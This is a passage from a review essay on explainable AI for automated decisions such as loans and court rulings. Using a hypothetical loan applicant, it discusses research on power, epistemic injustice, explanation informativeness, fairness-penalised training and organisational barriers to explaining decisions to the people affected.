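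The argument is less convincing where the two sides' interests overlap. A lender makes money from people who repay, so it has a reason to tell Ana truthfully how to qualify next year. It has much less reason to help her show that this year's refusal was a mistake, or that the address rule is unfair to women. An applicant should therefore trust an explanation more as advice than as a complete account of her grounds for complaint. Publishing the formula and the average figures for each group would help, because Ana could then work out all nine letters herself.

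Even an honest lender may pass on the wrong kind of knowledge. In *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, Kolářová and Schmude (2025) argue that most explanations only describe a system, whereas decision subjects also need a justification for it. Vredenburgh similarly wants lenders to state the reasons for their rules. This is a position paper, so Kolářová and Schmude give no evidence that justifications help people challenge decisions more successfully.

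### Whom the research serves

Lenders mostly choose among explanation methods that researchers have developed. Jin and colleagues argue in *Making Power Explicable in AI* that these methods favour technical insiders over everyone else, and they examine four choices that researchers make.

| Choice | Common practice | How it favours insiders, according to Jin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | Leave the audience vague | Explanations end up suiting people with technical training |
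| Design | Solve simplified problems, such as explaining photographs of everyday objects | Researchers work on what interests them, and users' harder problems wait |
| Evaluation | Skip rigorous tests, or reward explanations for looking reasonable | Developers gain trust, while users bear the cost of misplaced trust |
| Aim | Treat explainability as something that costs accuracy | Developers' usual priority, performance, comes first |

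Bhatt and colleagues (2020) found that most organisations using explanation methods used them to help engineers debug models. Okolo and Lin (2024) studied 12 practitioners working on social projects in the Global South. Many of those who had used explanation methods said their main motive was to help get their papers published.

On design, they draw on Nauta and colleagues' review of 312 papers. The three most common forms of explanation, at 27, 21 and 21 percent, were all types of feature attribution. Feature attribution includes the coloured maps that failed to help neurosurgeons judge brain scans. One surgeon compared the maps to asking which part of a car makes it move and being shown a dashboard with a little red on the accelerator and on several other controls.

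In their first project, Jin and colleagues scored explanations by plausibility because other researchers did. They began to have doubts when a doctor was satisfied with an explanation and said he could trust a prediction that was wrong.

Jin and colleagues conclude that the underlying cause is an imbalance of power. All four choices favour technical insiders, although the ethical principles behind explainable AI call for the opposite, and power means prevailing over opposition. They use the sociological idea of a path of least resistance to explain how this can happen without anyone giving orders. For example, a young researcher who uses the usual scores on the usual photographs can expect to publish sooner than one who spends a year interviewing patients.

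The pattern seems real, and other researchers have described parts of it independently. The argument that power explains it is weaker. The four cases come from the authors' own work on medical images, with supporting examples from other studies, and they are not compared with a field where power is more evenly spread. People can also benefit from a pattern without having caused it.

Ordinary research incentives could lead a researcher in a hurry to make the same four choices, even if no company gained from them. Photographs of bees are free and anyone can recognise a bee, whereas a study of brain scans needs neurosurgeons' time. Engineers who can try out a new method usually work nearby. A plausibility score is quick to compute once somebody has marked the images.

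Jin and colleagues answer that power shapes the incentives too. That may well be true, but if every incentive counts as an effect of power, it is hard to say what evidence would count against their diagnosis. A fairer test would look for cases where the two accounts predict different things. Suppose a public body set up a panel of patients and loan applicants on whom any researcher could test explanations cheaply. If inconvenience was the problem, most research groups should start using the panel. If the interests of companies were the problem, groups that depend on those companies' funding should use it less than others.

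The diagnosis also overlooks people in Ana's position. Jin and colleagues group all non-technical people together as users, but the users in their cases are mostly doctors, who have considerable power over patients. A better explanation might help a surgeon overrule a model while leaving the patient just as dependent on the surgeon. Similarly, a method designed around the loan officer's needs could shift power from the software firm to the lender without giving Ana any.

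### What people do with an explanation

People may not realise that an explanation would be useful to them. Harvard D3, a research institute, describes an experiment in which participants put a price on an explanation of an AI's high-risk label. They then received private information that made the explanation more valuable. For example, if they learned that the label was due to a gap in someone's employment, the private information would give them reason not to trust it. Yet they offered 25.6 percent less for the explanation than before, and offered more, by 23.7 percent, only when the researchers guided them through how the explanation and the private information fitted together. If loan applicants behave similarly, Ana might know that she has paid off her debts and still not see why she should ask which debts the lender counted.

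An explanation can also make people less inclined to defend themselves. *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a ResponseSource press release of November 2026, describes a study by researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin. They asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group read an explanation of how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation. The study measured their responses on seven-point scales.

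| Average rating | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process is reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional trust in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked), 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

The middle of the scale is 4, so participants with an explanation still leaned towards appealing, but less strongly. Explaining how the AI worked lowered the intention to appeal by 0.80 points, almost as much as explaining the recommendation, which lowered it by 0.93. This is worrying because a general account of how a system works doesn't usually show whether it made a mistake in a particular case.

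The researchers found that explanations increased trust mainly by making people feel respected, which accounted for 61 to 72 percent of the relationship. Marius Claudy, one of the researchers, said that "courts can help people feel that the process is fair" by making the reasoning clearer. A court that treats people with respect, as it should, can still make the wrong decision.

Whether fewer appeals are good depends on who stops appealing. Someone who accepts a correct ruling saves time and money, but someone who accepts a wrong one loses the chance to have it reversed. Suppose 1,000 people lose their cases, 100 of these rulings are wrong, and an appeal always corrects a wrong ruling. The table compares two hypothetical explanations.

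| | Appeals against the 100 wrong rulings | Appeals against the 900 correct rulings | All appeals | Wrong rulings left standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 40 | 360 | 400 | 60 |
| An explanation that reassures everyone | 30 | 270 | 300 | 70 |
| An explanation that helps people spot mistakes | 60 | 180 | 240 | 40 |

Both explanations reduce the number of appeals, and the more useful one reduces it further, so an average intention to appeal can't show which kind the Dublin participants read. Researchers could find out by planting mistakes in some of the imaginary rulings and comparing participants' intentions to appeal the rulings with and without mistakes. If explanations lowered both equally, that would be an example of Lukes's least visible form of power, because the explanations would make people content with decisions they had good reason to fight.

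Real litigants may also behave differently from people who imagine losing a case. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of evaluations, found no study of how AI-assisted processes in the UK justice system affected the people whose cases went through them. The evaluations it reviewed covered efficiency and task performance much better than fairness or whether people understood what was happening to them.

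### Whether anyone believes them

Ana might understand her explanation, find the mistake in her debt figure and still get nowhere because the loan officer trusts the figure on the screen more than her bank statement. This can be a case of epistemic injustice, a wrong done to someone as a knower. Jin and colleagues identify two assumptions that encourage it in AI: that people are inferior to models at knowing and reasoning, and that some groups of people are inferior to others.

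If the officer would have believed a better-dressed applicant with the same bank statement, Ana has suffered the kind of prejudice that Miranda Fricker had in mind. If the officer would have trusted the screen over anybody, Ana hasn't suffered from prejudice against people like her, but every applicant with a wrong record has the same problem. An explanation may even make that problem worse, because the officer can now point to three precise figures instead of only a score.

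Epistemic injustice can also mean that people lack the words for their situation, which is why the limited vocabulary that Bordt and colleagues describe matters here. Ana's formula contains income, debt and years at an address, so a feature attribution for her refusal can include only those three. If she had to move because her landlord sold the building, the attribution has no place for that fact, and neither does a complaint form with the same three headings. She could understand the whole letter and still be unable to state her objection in terms the lender accepts.

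A lack of knowledge becomes an injustice when people lack credibility or concepts because of their position in society, and suffer for it. Most people don't know how SHAP works, but nobody has wronged them. For the same reason, a clearer explanation is often the wrong remedy. Ana would gain more from a rule about how the lender must treat her evidence: "When an applicant sends a document that contradicts a recorded figure, a member of staff shall check that figure with its source before the lender uses it again." The lender could add a free-text box to the complaint form, but somebody would have to be responsible for replying to what people write in it.

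### Explanations with an institution behind them

Supporters of explanations can accept most of these objections and reply that an explanation shouldn't be expected to shift power on its own, but does so when people also have a right of appeal, an association to represent them or an independent auditor. A right of appeal obliges the lender to respond to what Ana has found. An auditor can choose which questions to ask, so the lender no longer controls the whole explanation. An association can help even when people have no alternative. One warehouse worker who refuses Sunday shifts will probably just lose hours, but 200 who refuse together might get the rule changed.

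Jin and colleagues also call for AI researchers to act collectively with the public and the communities that AI harms. The evidence that such alliances make explanations more effective is mostly indirect.

The iTutorGroup case shows what an institution can achieve. The company paid compensation and agreed to training, an anti-discrimination policy and further compliance checks. A rejected applicant would have struggled to obtain any of this alone. The payments were modest, averaging less than $1,825, because more than 200 people shared $365,000. But few people could afford to sue over one rejected application, so most of them would probably have received nothing without the agency. In the Uber case, the French drivers also had an association to complain for them.

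However, these cases are better evidence that regulators and associations can shift power than that explanations can. The agency alleged that iTutorGroup's software applied the age limits automatically and that no manager told the applicants they were too old. The Dutch authority found that Uber had told its drivers too little. In both cases, institutions got results even though the people affected had poor explanations or none.

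Rana concludes that whoever controls the records determines who can turn a feeling of unfair treatment into a claim that somebody can examine. Rana proposes that a company's responsibility should grow with its control over a system, its ability to foresee or limit harm, and its exclusive access to the evidence. Besides sending Ana a letter, her lender would then have to preserve the record it used and the version of the formula that scored her, so that an ombudsman could check them later. Rana reviewed legal standards, court decisions and reports but did not interview the people affected, so the review doesn't show how much the proposal would help them in practice.

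To find out whether explanations add anything, researchers would need to test them with and without support. They could plant a mistake in volunteers' records and give some volunteers nothing, some an explanation, some an adviser who can demand a review, and some both. Suppose that 2 in 100 people get the mistake corrected with nothing, 3 with an explanation, 10 with an adviser and 30 with both. An explanation alone adds 1 correction and an adviser alone adds 8, so if the two effects simply added up, 11 people with both would get the mistake corrected. The other 19 corrections come from the combination, and the supporters are right. If only 11 or 12 people with both got the mistake corrected, almost all of the gain would come from the adviser, and a lender or regulator with a limited budget should spend it on advisers.

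The Dublin experiment poses a problem for the simplest version of the reply, because a right of appeal is of little use to people whom an explanation has persuaded not to use it. Participants imagined a court decision they could appeal, and explanations made them less inclined to do so.

One remedy is for an independent reviewer to check a random sample of refusals without waiting for anyone to complain. If 20 of a lender's 1,000 refusals a year are mistakes, a sample of 100 would contain two of them on average. This wouldn't help most of the people wrongly refused, and it would give only a rough estimate of the error rate, but the lender couldn't improve the result by making its refusal letters more reassuring.

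## Methods for writing these values into requirements

A reviewer checking a sample of refusals needs a standard to judge them by, and the lender needs to know that standard before it builds the system. Researchers have proposed methods for most of the steps involved: deciding whom the explanations are for, finding out what those people need, choosing and training a model, and writing the tests. They have tried few of these methods on people in Ana's position.

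### Deciding whom the explanation serves

A project usually starts with a stakeholder analysis, which lists everyone who uses the system, checks it or is affected by its decisions, and what each of them wants. The five classes that Langer and colleagues describe can serve as a first draft. Dhar and colleagues use four: developers, operators, validators such as auditors, and decision subjects. They turn the list into a design brief by asking who needs the explanation, what that person needs to understand, and how to deliver it.

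For Ana, the brief might record that she knows little about lending or models, and that she needs to see the figures the lender used and what would have changed the result. It might also include the format that would suit her, a plain letter with an online calculator. Dhar and colleagues similarly match decision subjects with text and interactive tools, and developers with tables of attributions.

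The paper illustrates its method with an imagined hospital whose model predicts which heart-failure patients will be readmitted within 30 days. The intended reader is the clinician, who needs reasons for one patient, and the hospital has little money for computing, so the paper chooses SHAP values in a ranked bar chart. It then points out that this design leaves out the patient, and that a senior cardiologist and an overworked junior doctor may need different things. No hospital has tested the framework, but the example is a useful warning because, once the team has written "clinician" under "who", every later choice is sensible but none brings the patient back into the design.

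Two questions about power help if the team asks them before it picks a reader: who does the system work for, and who can it put at risk? Ana's lender works for its owners and for loan officers who want quick decisions. It puts at risk the people it wrongly refuses and the people it approves for loans they can't repay. A sensible rule is to write a separate design brief for each group the system can put at risk. This takes an afternoon, and it would have kept the patient from being left out of the design in the hospital example.

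### Asking people what they need

Value-sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and colleagues developed from the 1990s onwards, gives this work a structure. The design team considers which values are at stake and for whom, including people who never use the system. It then consults those people and examines how each technical choice helps or hinders the values. The team repeats these steps as the design changes.

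The philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2013) added a method for turning values into something an engineer can build, in which each value leads to norms and each norm leads to design requirements. At Ana's lender, accountability leads to the norm that applicants can correct their records, which leads to the requirement that the lender show every figure before it refuses anyone. Tracing each requirement back to a norm is a good check, since a requirement that serves no norm is probably there out of habit. Choosing the norms and requirements takes judgement, though, and two teams can start from "fairness" and end up with opposite requirements. Case studies show that teams can use value-sensitive design, but the studies rarely compare the result with what the same team would have built without it.

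Nakao, Strappelli and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Responsible AI*, carried out this kind of inquiry at a bank in Italy. They held four two-hour workshops, two with six loan officers and two with six data scientists, and gave both groups 1,000 real, anonymised loan applications to examine for unfairness.

Data scientists wanted statistics about groups and were wary of comparing individuals. One asked, "How do we assess that two people are similar?" Loan officers cared more about whether similar people got similar treatment, and repeatedly raised the question of whether an applicant could afford the loan. Both professions thought it unfair to use gender or citizenship. They were less sure about age, since young people have had little time to build a credit history.

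The researchers built a tool called FairHIL from these findings. It shows how the inputs influence one another and the decision, approval rates for combinations of groups, and similar applications that had different results. They watched eight loan officers and nine data scientists use it for an hour each. Seven data scientists and four loan officers said they would use a function for defining their own measures, which the loan officers wanted to use for affordability. Four of the eight loan officers had trouble with the idea of a sensitive feature, often taking it to mean any input that mattered. The study measured participants' opinions and workload, but not whether they found more unfairness with the tool than without it.

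No applicants took part, so some relevant questions may have been missed. When the bank's data showed a higher approval rate for Italian citizens, one loan officer considered the gap worth noting, while another saw "nothing unusual", because citizens usually earn more. That explanation may be right, but an applicant from abroad might have asked whether the bank counted foreign income properly, or why it needed a long Italian credit history.

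Studies with affected people are rarer. In *Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services*, Brown, Chouldechova and colleagues (2019) ran workshops on algorithms in child welfare with 83 people, including families involved with the system, agency staff and service providers. Participants were uncomfortable with algorithms because they distrusted the existing system, and the researchers identified more transparency and better communication as ways to increase their comfort. The distrust is the more useful finding, because a team that asked these families only which chart they preferred would not have learned that their main objection was to the agency. Comfort is also a doubtful goal, for the same reason that perceived fairness is.

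Cheng and colleagues (2021), as described by Nakao and colleagues, interviewed parents and social workers who were exploring a model's predictions of child maltreatment. The participants could compare groups, pairs of cases, and one case with all the others. This method is closer to what Ana's lender needs, because people can react to particular decisions without first learning the vocabulary of fairness.

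*Equity Bias* (Lockwood, 2026) proposes that affected communities take part throughout a system's life, in three stages: Equity Archaeology, Co-Creating Meaning and Ongoing Accountability. It argues that no system can be neutral, so developers should include more perspectives and show whose knowledge the system uses. The proposal is conceptual, and more perspectives won't settle a disagreement by themselves. Somebody still has to decide whether to keep the address rule if loan officers want it and applicants don't.

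The usual objection to participation is that organisations listen and change nothing. The share of suggestions adopted is a poor test of this. A lender could accept all 30 of an applicant panel's proposals about the wording of letters, reject all 10 about the address rule, and report that it adopted 75 percent. It would be better to require the lender to publish every proposal with its answer and reasons, and to get the panel's consent before weakening certain requirements. Some lenders would refuse to give a panel that power, but their refusal would at least show people how much influence they would have before they agreed to take part.

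### When to settle each requirement

*Mapping the Potential of Explainable AI for Fairness Along the AI Lifecycle* (Deck, Schomäcker and colleagues, 2024) separates eight fairness aims and places each at the project stage where it matters most. The last column of the table applies these aims to Ana's lender.

| Aim | Stage | What Ana's lender has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding fairness | Defining the problem | Whether equal approval rates or equal error rates matter more |
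| Fair data | Collecting and analysing data, choosing inputs | Whether past records include enough women who moved often |
| Formal fairness | Building and evaluating the model | The largest acceptable gap in error rates |
| Perceived fairness | Evaluation, launch and use | Whether volunteers can tell the model from a biased copy |
| Fairness with human oversight | Use | When a loan officer may overrule the score |
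| Empowering fairness | Use | How applicants correct, contest and improve a result |
| Long-term fairness | Use and later versions | How often to measure the gaps again |
| Informational fairness | Every stage | What to publish about all of the above |

Deck and colleagues define an explanation as anything that helps people understand a system, including descriptions of the data, statistics about outcomes and the name of someone to contact. They need this broad definition because a chart of SHAP values would contribute little to most of these rows.

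Deck and colleagues don't offer the map as a guideline, and they test it only on a past case, COMPAS, a program that estimates for US courts how likely defendants are to reoffend. Its maker had checked one fairness criterion, and journalists later showed that the program failed another. Deck and colleagues suggest that the company might have anticipated the backlash if it had tested both. That seems right, but they already knew which criterion the journalists had chosen.

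Each requirement needs a deadline for settling it, which may be much earlier than the stage where it matters. A project manager could wrongly conclude from the map that several of the aims can wait because they belong to the period of use. Ana will contest her refusal after the launch, but if the lender's database overwrites debts every month, the evidence will be gone by the time she complains.

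### Choosing a model that explanations can describe

The choice of model has to be settled first, according to a mathematical result from November 2026. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) found that common methods for explaining one decision add nothing to what a person knows about the model unless the person already knows that it is fairly simple.

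Their definition works by elimination. Let F be the set of all models that the lender might be using, as far as Ana knows. Her score of 32 rules out every model that would have scored her differently, which leaves the set F_predict. The explanation she gets also rules out every model that would have produced a different one, which leaves F_explain. The explanation is informative if, for a random group of other applicants, there is some chance that F_predict allows a combination of scores that F_explain rules out. Otherwise, Ana has learned nothing from it about how the model treats anyone else.

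Suppose Ana knows that the lender adds up weighted inputs and a constant. Her explanation gives 1 point per unit of income, −2 per unit of debt and 2 per year at her address. Her inputs contribute 36 − 8 + 4 = 32 points and her score is 32, so the constant must be 0. Only one model fits, so she can compute anybody's score from their inputs.

Now suppose the model could be any smooth function. It could have these slopes in a small region around Ana's figures and do anything outside it, so the explanation doesn't rule out any result for other applicants. Günther and colleagues prove that slopes are uninformative even when the model could be any weighted sum with tiny ripples added. They found the same pattern for other methods.

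| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | Any differentiable function | The slopes are limited and can't change abruptly |
| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | The tree has a known maximum depth |
| Anchors (a rule that usually gives this result) | A decision tree of any depth | The depth is limited, or the rule has no exceptions |
| Counterfactual that may not be the nearest | A decision tree of any depth, or any continuous function | The tree's depth is limited, or the slopes are limited and the lender also states the new score |

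A counterfactual that is guaranteed to be the nearest one is informative even for complex models, because everyone closer to Ana than that counterfactual must get the same result as she did. Practical methods search for a nearby counterfactual but don't guarantee that it is the nearest. Collecting more explanations doesn't help, because the negative results hold for any finite number of them. Having an honest lender doesn't help either, because the proofs already assume good intentions and perfectly computed explanations.

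The result for SHAP also holds for models that only add up a contribution from each input, if those contributions can be arbitrarily complicated. Ana might learn that two years at her address scored 8 points below the average and still not know what three years would score, which a published points table would show.

The theorem is less damaging than it may sound because it concerns what Ana can rule out with certainty, and real models are seldom as erratic as the ones in the proofs. The proofs also rely on continuous data, in which no two people share an exact figure, whereas thousands of applicants may have been at their address for "2 years". Ana can still learn from a counterfactual that she would pass with exactly the figures it gives. Her difficulty is that she will rarely match them exactly, and she will naturally assume that slightly different figures would also work.

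A published limit makes that assumption safe. Suppose the lender guarantees that the score never changes by more than 2 points per unit of any input, and tells Ana that an income of 50 would give her 46 points. That is 6 more than the 40 she needs, which covers changes of up to 3 units in total. If she finds a job that pays 50, but loses her two years at her address and takes on 1 more unit of debt, she still scores 50 − 10 + 0 = 40. An income of 44 would give her exactly 40 points, so she would know that moving for such a job could lose her the loan.

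This is a good argument for settling explainability before training. The lender can cap the depth of a tree or the steepness of a score when it specifies the model, and tell applicants about the cap. If it trains an unrestricted model and adds SHAP afterwards, the explanations can't provide the missing guarantee. An engineer could measure the finished model's limits, but if they were too loose to be useful, the lender would have to retrain the model. Günther and colleagues stress that being informative is only a minimum, and that an informative explanation can still be useless to its reader.

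Restricting a model to a simple form may make it less accurate. The lender can measure the loss by training a restricted and an unrestricted model on the same records and publishing the difference in accuracy. If the restricted model would wrongly refuse 5 more people in 1,000, the panel and the ombudsman can debate whether readable reasons justify those extra refusals, instead of each assuming whatever figure suits its case.

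Popoola and Sheppard also favour deciding early. They rate directly readable models highest against their five axioms, models trained for equal explanations second, and post-hoc methods last. The ratings describe what each kind of system can achieve if its designers try. Ana's formula is fully readable but still fails one of the axioms, because the address counts against women on average.

### Training for equal explanations

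A developer can penalise unequal explanations during training, so that the model has to trade them off against errors on past records. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation*, minimise

total loss = prediction loss + λ₁ × explanation gap + λ₂ × outcome gap

where λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each gap matters. To find the explanation gap, they explain the same person twice, once in comparison with the average member of each group who had the same true outcome, and measure how far the two explanations differ.

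Suppose that women and men who repaid have the same averages as the women and men who apply to Ana's lender. Compared with the average woman, Ana's attributions are −4 for income, −2 for debt and −4 for her address. Compared with the average man, they are −4, −2 and −12. Only the address differs, by 8 points. For a weighted sum, Popoola and Sheppard give the penalty as

‖w ⊙ (b₁ − b₀)‖²

where w is the list of weights, b₁ and b₀ are the two groups' averages, and ⊙ multiplies them input by input. The lender's penalty is 0² + 0² + (2 × 4)² = 64. If training reduced the address weight from 2 to 1, the penalty would fall to 16. (The full method first rescales each explanation, which complicates the sum but not the idea.)

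The penalty therefore pushes the model away from inputs on which the groups differ, even if those inputs are good predictors. λ₁ sets how strong this push is. If halving the address weight adds 0.02 to the prediction loss and takes 48 off the penalty, the change lowers the total loss whenever λ₁ is above about 0.0004. A developer who picks λ₁ is deciding how much accuracy to give up for more equal explanations, probably without anyone else noticing.

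Accuracy fell very slightly in tests on four datasets. The table compares ordinary training with the penalised version. F1 measures accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1, balancing false alarms against missed cases.

| Data | Explanation gap | F1 | Gap in error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 0.190 → 0.066 | 0.830 → 0.833 | 0.333 → 0.120 |
| Income | 0.191 → 0.054 | 0.669 → 0.676 | 0.142 → 0.141 |
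| Bank marketing | 0.169 → 0.057 | 0.538 → 0.534 | 0.076 → 0.062 |
| Reoffending | 0.193 → 0.034 | 0.967 → 0.967 | 0.023 → 0.023 |

Training took roughly 8 to 16 times as long, which hardly matters for a small credit model but could matter for a large one. Across 140 trained models, the gap in error rates accounted for only about 6 percent of the variation in the explanation gap, so a lender can't assume that closing one gap will close the other.

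These results call for caution. The penalised models predictably did well on the measure they were trained to reduce. The reoffending results look wrong. Models usually predict reoffending from these records correctly only about two-thirds of the time, so an F1 of 0.967 suggests that one of the inputs revealed the answer. A follow-up experiment on the same records also reports an explanation gap of 0.030 with no penalty, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.193 in the main comparison. The credit result is more believable, but it comes from only 1,000 records.

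A model can also learn to satisfy the measure without becoming fairer. Dimanov and colleagues similarly made protected attributes look unimportant while outcomes got worse. The lender should check the finished model with a different explanation method and count its decisions by group.

Developers can avoid fixing λ₁ in advance. In *GESD*, Popoola and Sheppard use an evolutionary algorithm to search for models that do well on accuracy, fair outcomes and equally stable explanations. The search produces models with different trade-offs, and a panel of applicants could compare three finished models much more easily than three values of λ₁. *Fair Recourse for All* keeps the model unchanged and searches for counterfactuals that give groups equally good options. That might improve Ana's letter, but it would not change the address rule.

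### Six requirements for Ana's lender

The campaign group Privacy International has published the most practical set of demands for explanations of automated decisions about workers, *Transparency and explainability for algorithmic decisions at work* (2026). It is about platforms such as delivery apps, but much of it would suit a lender. It calls for a public register of algorithms, for every decision to come with reasons and a route to human review, and for workers' representatives and researchers to be able to test the system.

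The table combines some of these demands with the methods above. The thresholds are illustrative, and a real project would have to justify its own.

| Requirement | Measure | Threshold | Responsible | If the lender fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable model | An outside engineer recomputes past scores from the published points table | All of 1,000 scores match | Head of modelling | The model doesn't go into use |
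| Equal fidelity | Share of letters in each group that name the factor with the largest attribution as the main reason | At least 98% in every group | Head of customer letters | Everyone with a wrong letter gets a new one and a new deadline to appeal |
| Sight and correction of data | Share of applicants who see every figure before a refusal, and time from proof of an error to a new score | 100%, and five working days | Data manager | The refusal lapses until the lender has rescored the application |
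| Reasons chosen by a published rule | Two people apply the rule separately to 200 files | The same reasons in all 200 | Compliance officer | The lender rewrites the rule and reissues the letters |
| Timely review | Days until someone with power to reverse the decision sends a reasoned reply | 14 days in 95% of cases, 30 in all | Head of reviews | The case goes to the ombudsman at the lender's expense |
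| Outside reporting | Quarterly figures on approvals, main reasons, corrections and reversals by group, plus 100 randomly chosen refusals | Within 30 days of the quarter's end | Board | The ombudsman can suspend automated refusals |

The consequences in the last column make these requirements a form of accountability. Some of these consequences need the backing of a law or a contract, since an ombudsman can't suspend anything under a lender's internal policy alone.

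The fidelity requirement conflicts with privacy. The lender never asks about sex, so it can't compare the letters it sends to women with those it sends to men. Applicants could voluntarily give this information to the ombudsman, who would match it to the letters and send back only totals. Privacy International wants registers to confirm that an algorithm uses no sensitive data. That could still be true of the lender's algorithm, because the data would be used only for testing. Volunteers may differ from other applicants, though, and a group of 20 would fail the 98 percent test after a single wrong letter. *MESD* (2026) proposes a measure for overlapping groups, such as older women, and includes a statistical adjustment for small groups.

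For the published rule, the lender might compare every applicant with the average of all applicants in the previous year, list each input that lowered the score with the largest first, and give the smallest sufficient change in each. Ana's letter would then have to mention her address (−8), her income (−4) and her debts (−2), in that order. Nobody could try out nine accurate letters and keep the one that drew the fewest complaints. Staff also couldn't leave out a reason that would only confuse a particular applicant, but a person could add a short note to the standard list.

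Publishing the points also makes the score easier to game. Ana could borrow 4 from a friend, clear her recorded debts and reach 40 points while still owing as much as before. Deck and colleagues add that exact advice about a threshold can be unfair in itself if only some clients get it. Publishing the rule to everyone deals with that unfairness but gives more people the chance to cheat. The lender could ask where a sudden repayment came from, which would intrude somewhat on Ana's privacy, or rely more on inputs that are hard to fake. Time at an address is one such input, which may partly explain why lenders like it.

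Privacy International asks companies to state how long a review should take and how many staff do the work, but it sets no time limit. The staffing figure is very useful alongside a limit because it helps outsiders see well in advance that a company will miss it. Suppose a lender has a 14-day limit and five reviewers, who each have 120 hours a month and spend 3 hours on a case. They can finish 5 × 120 ÷ 3 = 200 cases a month. If 300 people a month ask for a review, the backlog grows by 100 cases every month, and the lender will eventually miss its limit.

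The group also wants companies to reveal whether a problem affects other people. If a platform suspends a driver for faking a location, it should say whether other nearby drivers had trouble with the app's location data. A lender could tell Ana that 40 applicants corrected their debt figures that month. She couldn't find this out alone, and it would give her a good reason to check her own figures.

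The recommendations don't include regular reports to a regulator, and the group's sample register shows why somebody should check what companies publish. One invented entry gives the rate at which staff overruled a system "from 2021 to 2024", although the system started in October 2023. The same entry records that the company met a union and sent out a survey, but not whether anything changed as a result.

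With these six requirements, Ana would see a debt of 4 on the screen before the lender refused her. She would send proof that she had paid it off and have her loan within about a week. An applicant with no error in her file would get prompt, accurate reasons but still be refused, because nothing in the table forbids the address rule. The quarterly report would show that this rule was the main reason for refusal for far more women than men. Making the lender act on that would take a further requirement, for instance that it remove any input responsible for a gap of more than 5 points between groups unless the input improves predictions by a stated amount.

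That 5 is as open to dispute as any other threshold. If the lender sends 10,000 refusal letters a year, 98 percent fidelity permits 200 wrong ones and 99.5 percent permits 50. If meeting the stricter standard takes another employee at 40,000 euros a year, each wrong letter avoided costs about 267 euros. That may seem a lot to the lender and very little to someone who has spent a year fixing the wrong thing. A lender that sets its own thresholds will be tempted to choose ones it already meets, while applicants don't see the costs, some of which they may pay through higher interest. An outside body could choose the thresholds after hearing both sides, as long as the lender first publishes what several options would cost, in enough detail for others to challenge its estimates.

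## Obstacles met in organisations and public bodies

Ana's lender can meet its six requirements only if staff write explanations with applicants in mind, the lender can inspect its own model, and somebody knows which applicants are women. Organisations that have tried to explain automated decisions have often lacked at least one of these.

### Explanations that stay inside the organisation

For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) interviewed roughly fifty people at about thirty organisations and found that explanations mostly help engineers. In the paper's eight examples, five of the explanations went to engineers, three to specialists such as loan officers, and none to the people affected. Even the counterfactuals for a model about access to Medicare, the US public health insurance programme, went to engineers.

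The organisations had some good reasons for not showing explanations to customers. Explanations could show that a model relied on coincidences in the data, which engineers could fix but customers couldn't. Some explanations took too long to compute, and others risked revealing private data. Many organisations also hadn't worked out what they wanted explanations for.

More recent evidence mostly confirms this. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. Twenty wanted explanations to increase trust and 18 wanted to debug a model, while only three mentioned complying with regulations. Fifteen had difficulty explaining results to end users, and only four had tested their explanations on users. Twenty-six said explanations had helped at least moderately, but this is weak evidence because 15 of the 34 didn't know how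 to check whether an explanation was any good.

Finance is different because regulators ask questions about AI systems. Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2026), in *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, asked 20 finance professionals, mostly in Europe, to rank accuracy, compliance, ease of understanding, cost and speed. Most treated accuracy and compliance as conditions a system must meet before the other three matter. A consultant who certifies AI systems said that without explainability "you would just not get the approval". But another participant said the explanations were "for the regulator mostly". One who worked under a weaker regime said of regulators, "I don't really get the questions."

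The law therefore seems able to change who reads explanations, but regulators who ask only about the model won't help Ana much. They would also need to ask for a sample of refusal letters. The study interviewed only professionals, so it is weak evidence about what customers receive.

Better technique can help too. One participant showed SHAP charts to a business team, who couldn't follow them because they were used to the coefficients of simpler models. To match how the team already thought, the participant had to sort the inputs by hand into those that raised the result, those that lowered it and those with a more complicated effect. Somebody could do the same for loan applicants, but applicants have nothing to offer comparable to the team's approval of a project. Computing demands also limit what organisations attempt. One participant pointed out that counterfactuals need "a very expensive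 search if it's a big model".

Okolo and Lin (2024), in *Explainable AI in Practice*, interviewed 12 people working on social projects in the Global South, such as detecting crop disease and distributing aid. All 12 thought explanations would help their own work, partly by making their publications clearer, but only three used explanation methods. Three is too few to establish why practitioners explain models, but the study is better evidence of why they don't. Participants lacked expertise and convenient tools, and their projects had other priorities. Some also doubted that explanations would help users with little experience of data or AI. One participant, who worked on aid programmes, wanted people to have a general sense of how the algorithm worked and "to feel comfortable with it". Explanations could achieve this, just as they could increase perceived fairness, without helping anyone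 find a mistake.

Training and better tools would remove some of these obstacles, and they mostly take money. Staff time also takes money, and *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) describes explaining AI at work as a team effort that needs managers to decide how long staff can spend on it. Other obstacles are harder to remove with money. *Transparent AI* (2025) notes that some people resist readable systems because they fear exposing errors or bias in how their organisation already works. A manager with that fear has no reason to fund better explanations, so somebody outside the organisation has to be able to demand them.

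### Research on a narrow range of people

Few explanation researchers test their methods on people. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to review 617 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. They found that 77 percent proposed a new method, but only 11 percent included a user study. These figures are approximate, because the model's answers matched the researchers' own on 22 of the 25 they checked by hand.

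When researchers do recruit people, they mostly recruit in Western countries. Peters and Carman object in *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research* (2024) that researchers then generalise to all people, although psychologists have found that people in different cultures explain things differently. The experiments on loans, parole and court rulings described earlier all took place in the United States or the United Kingdom.

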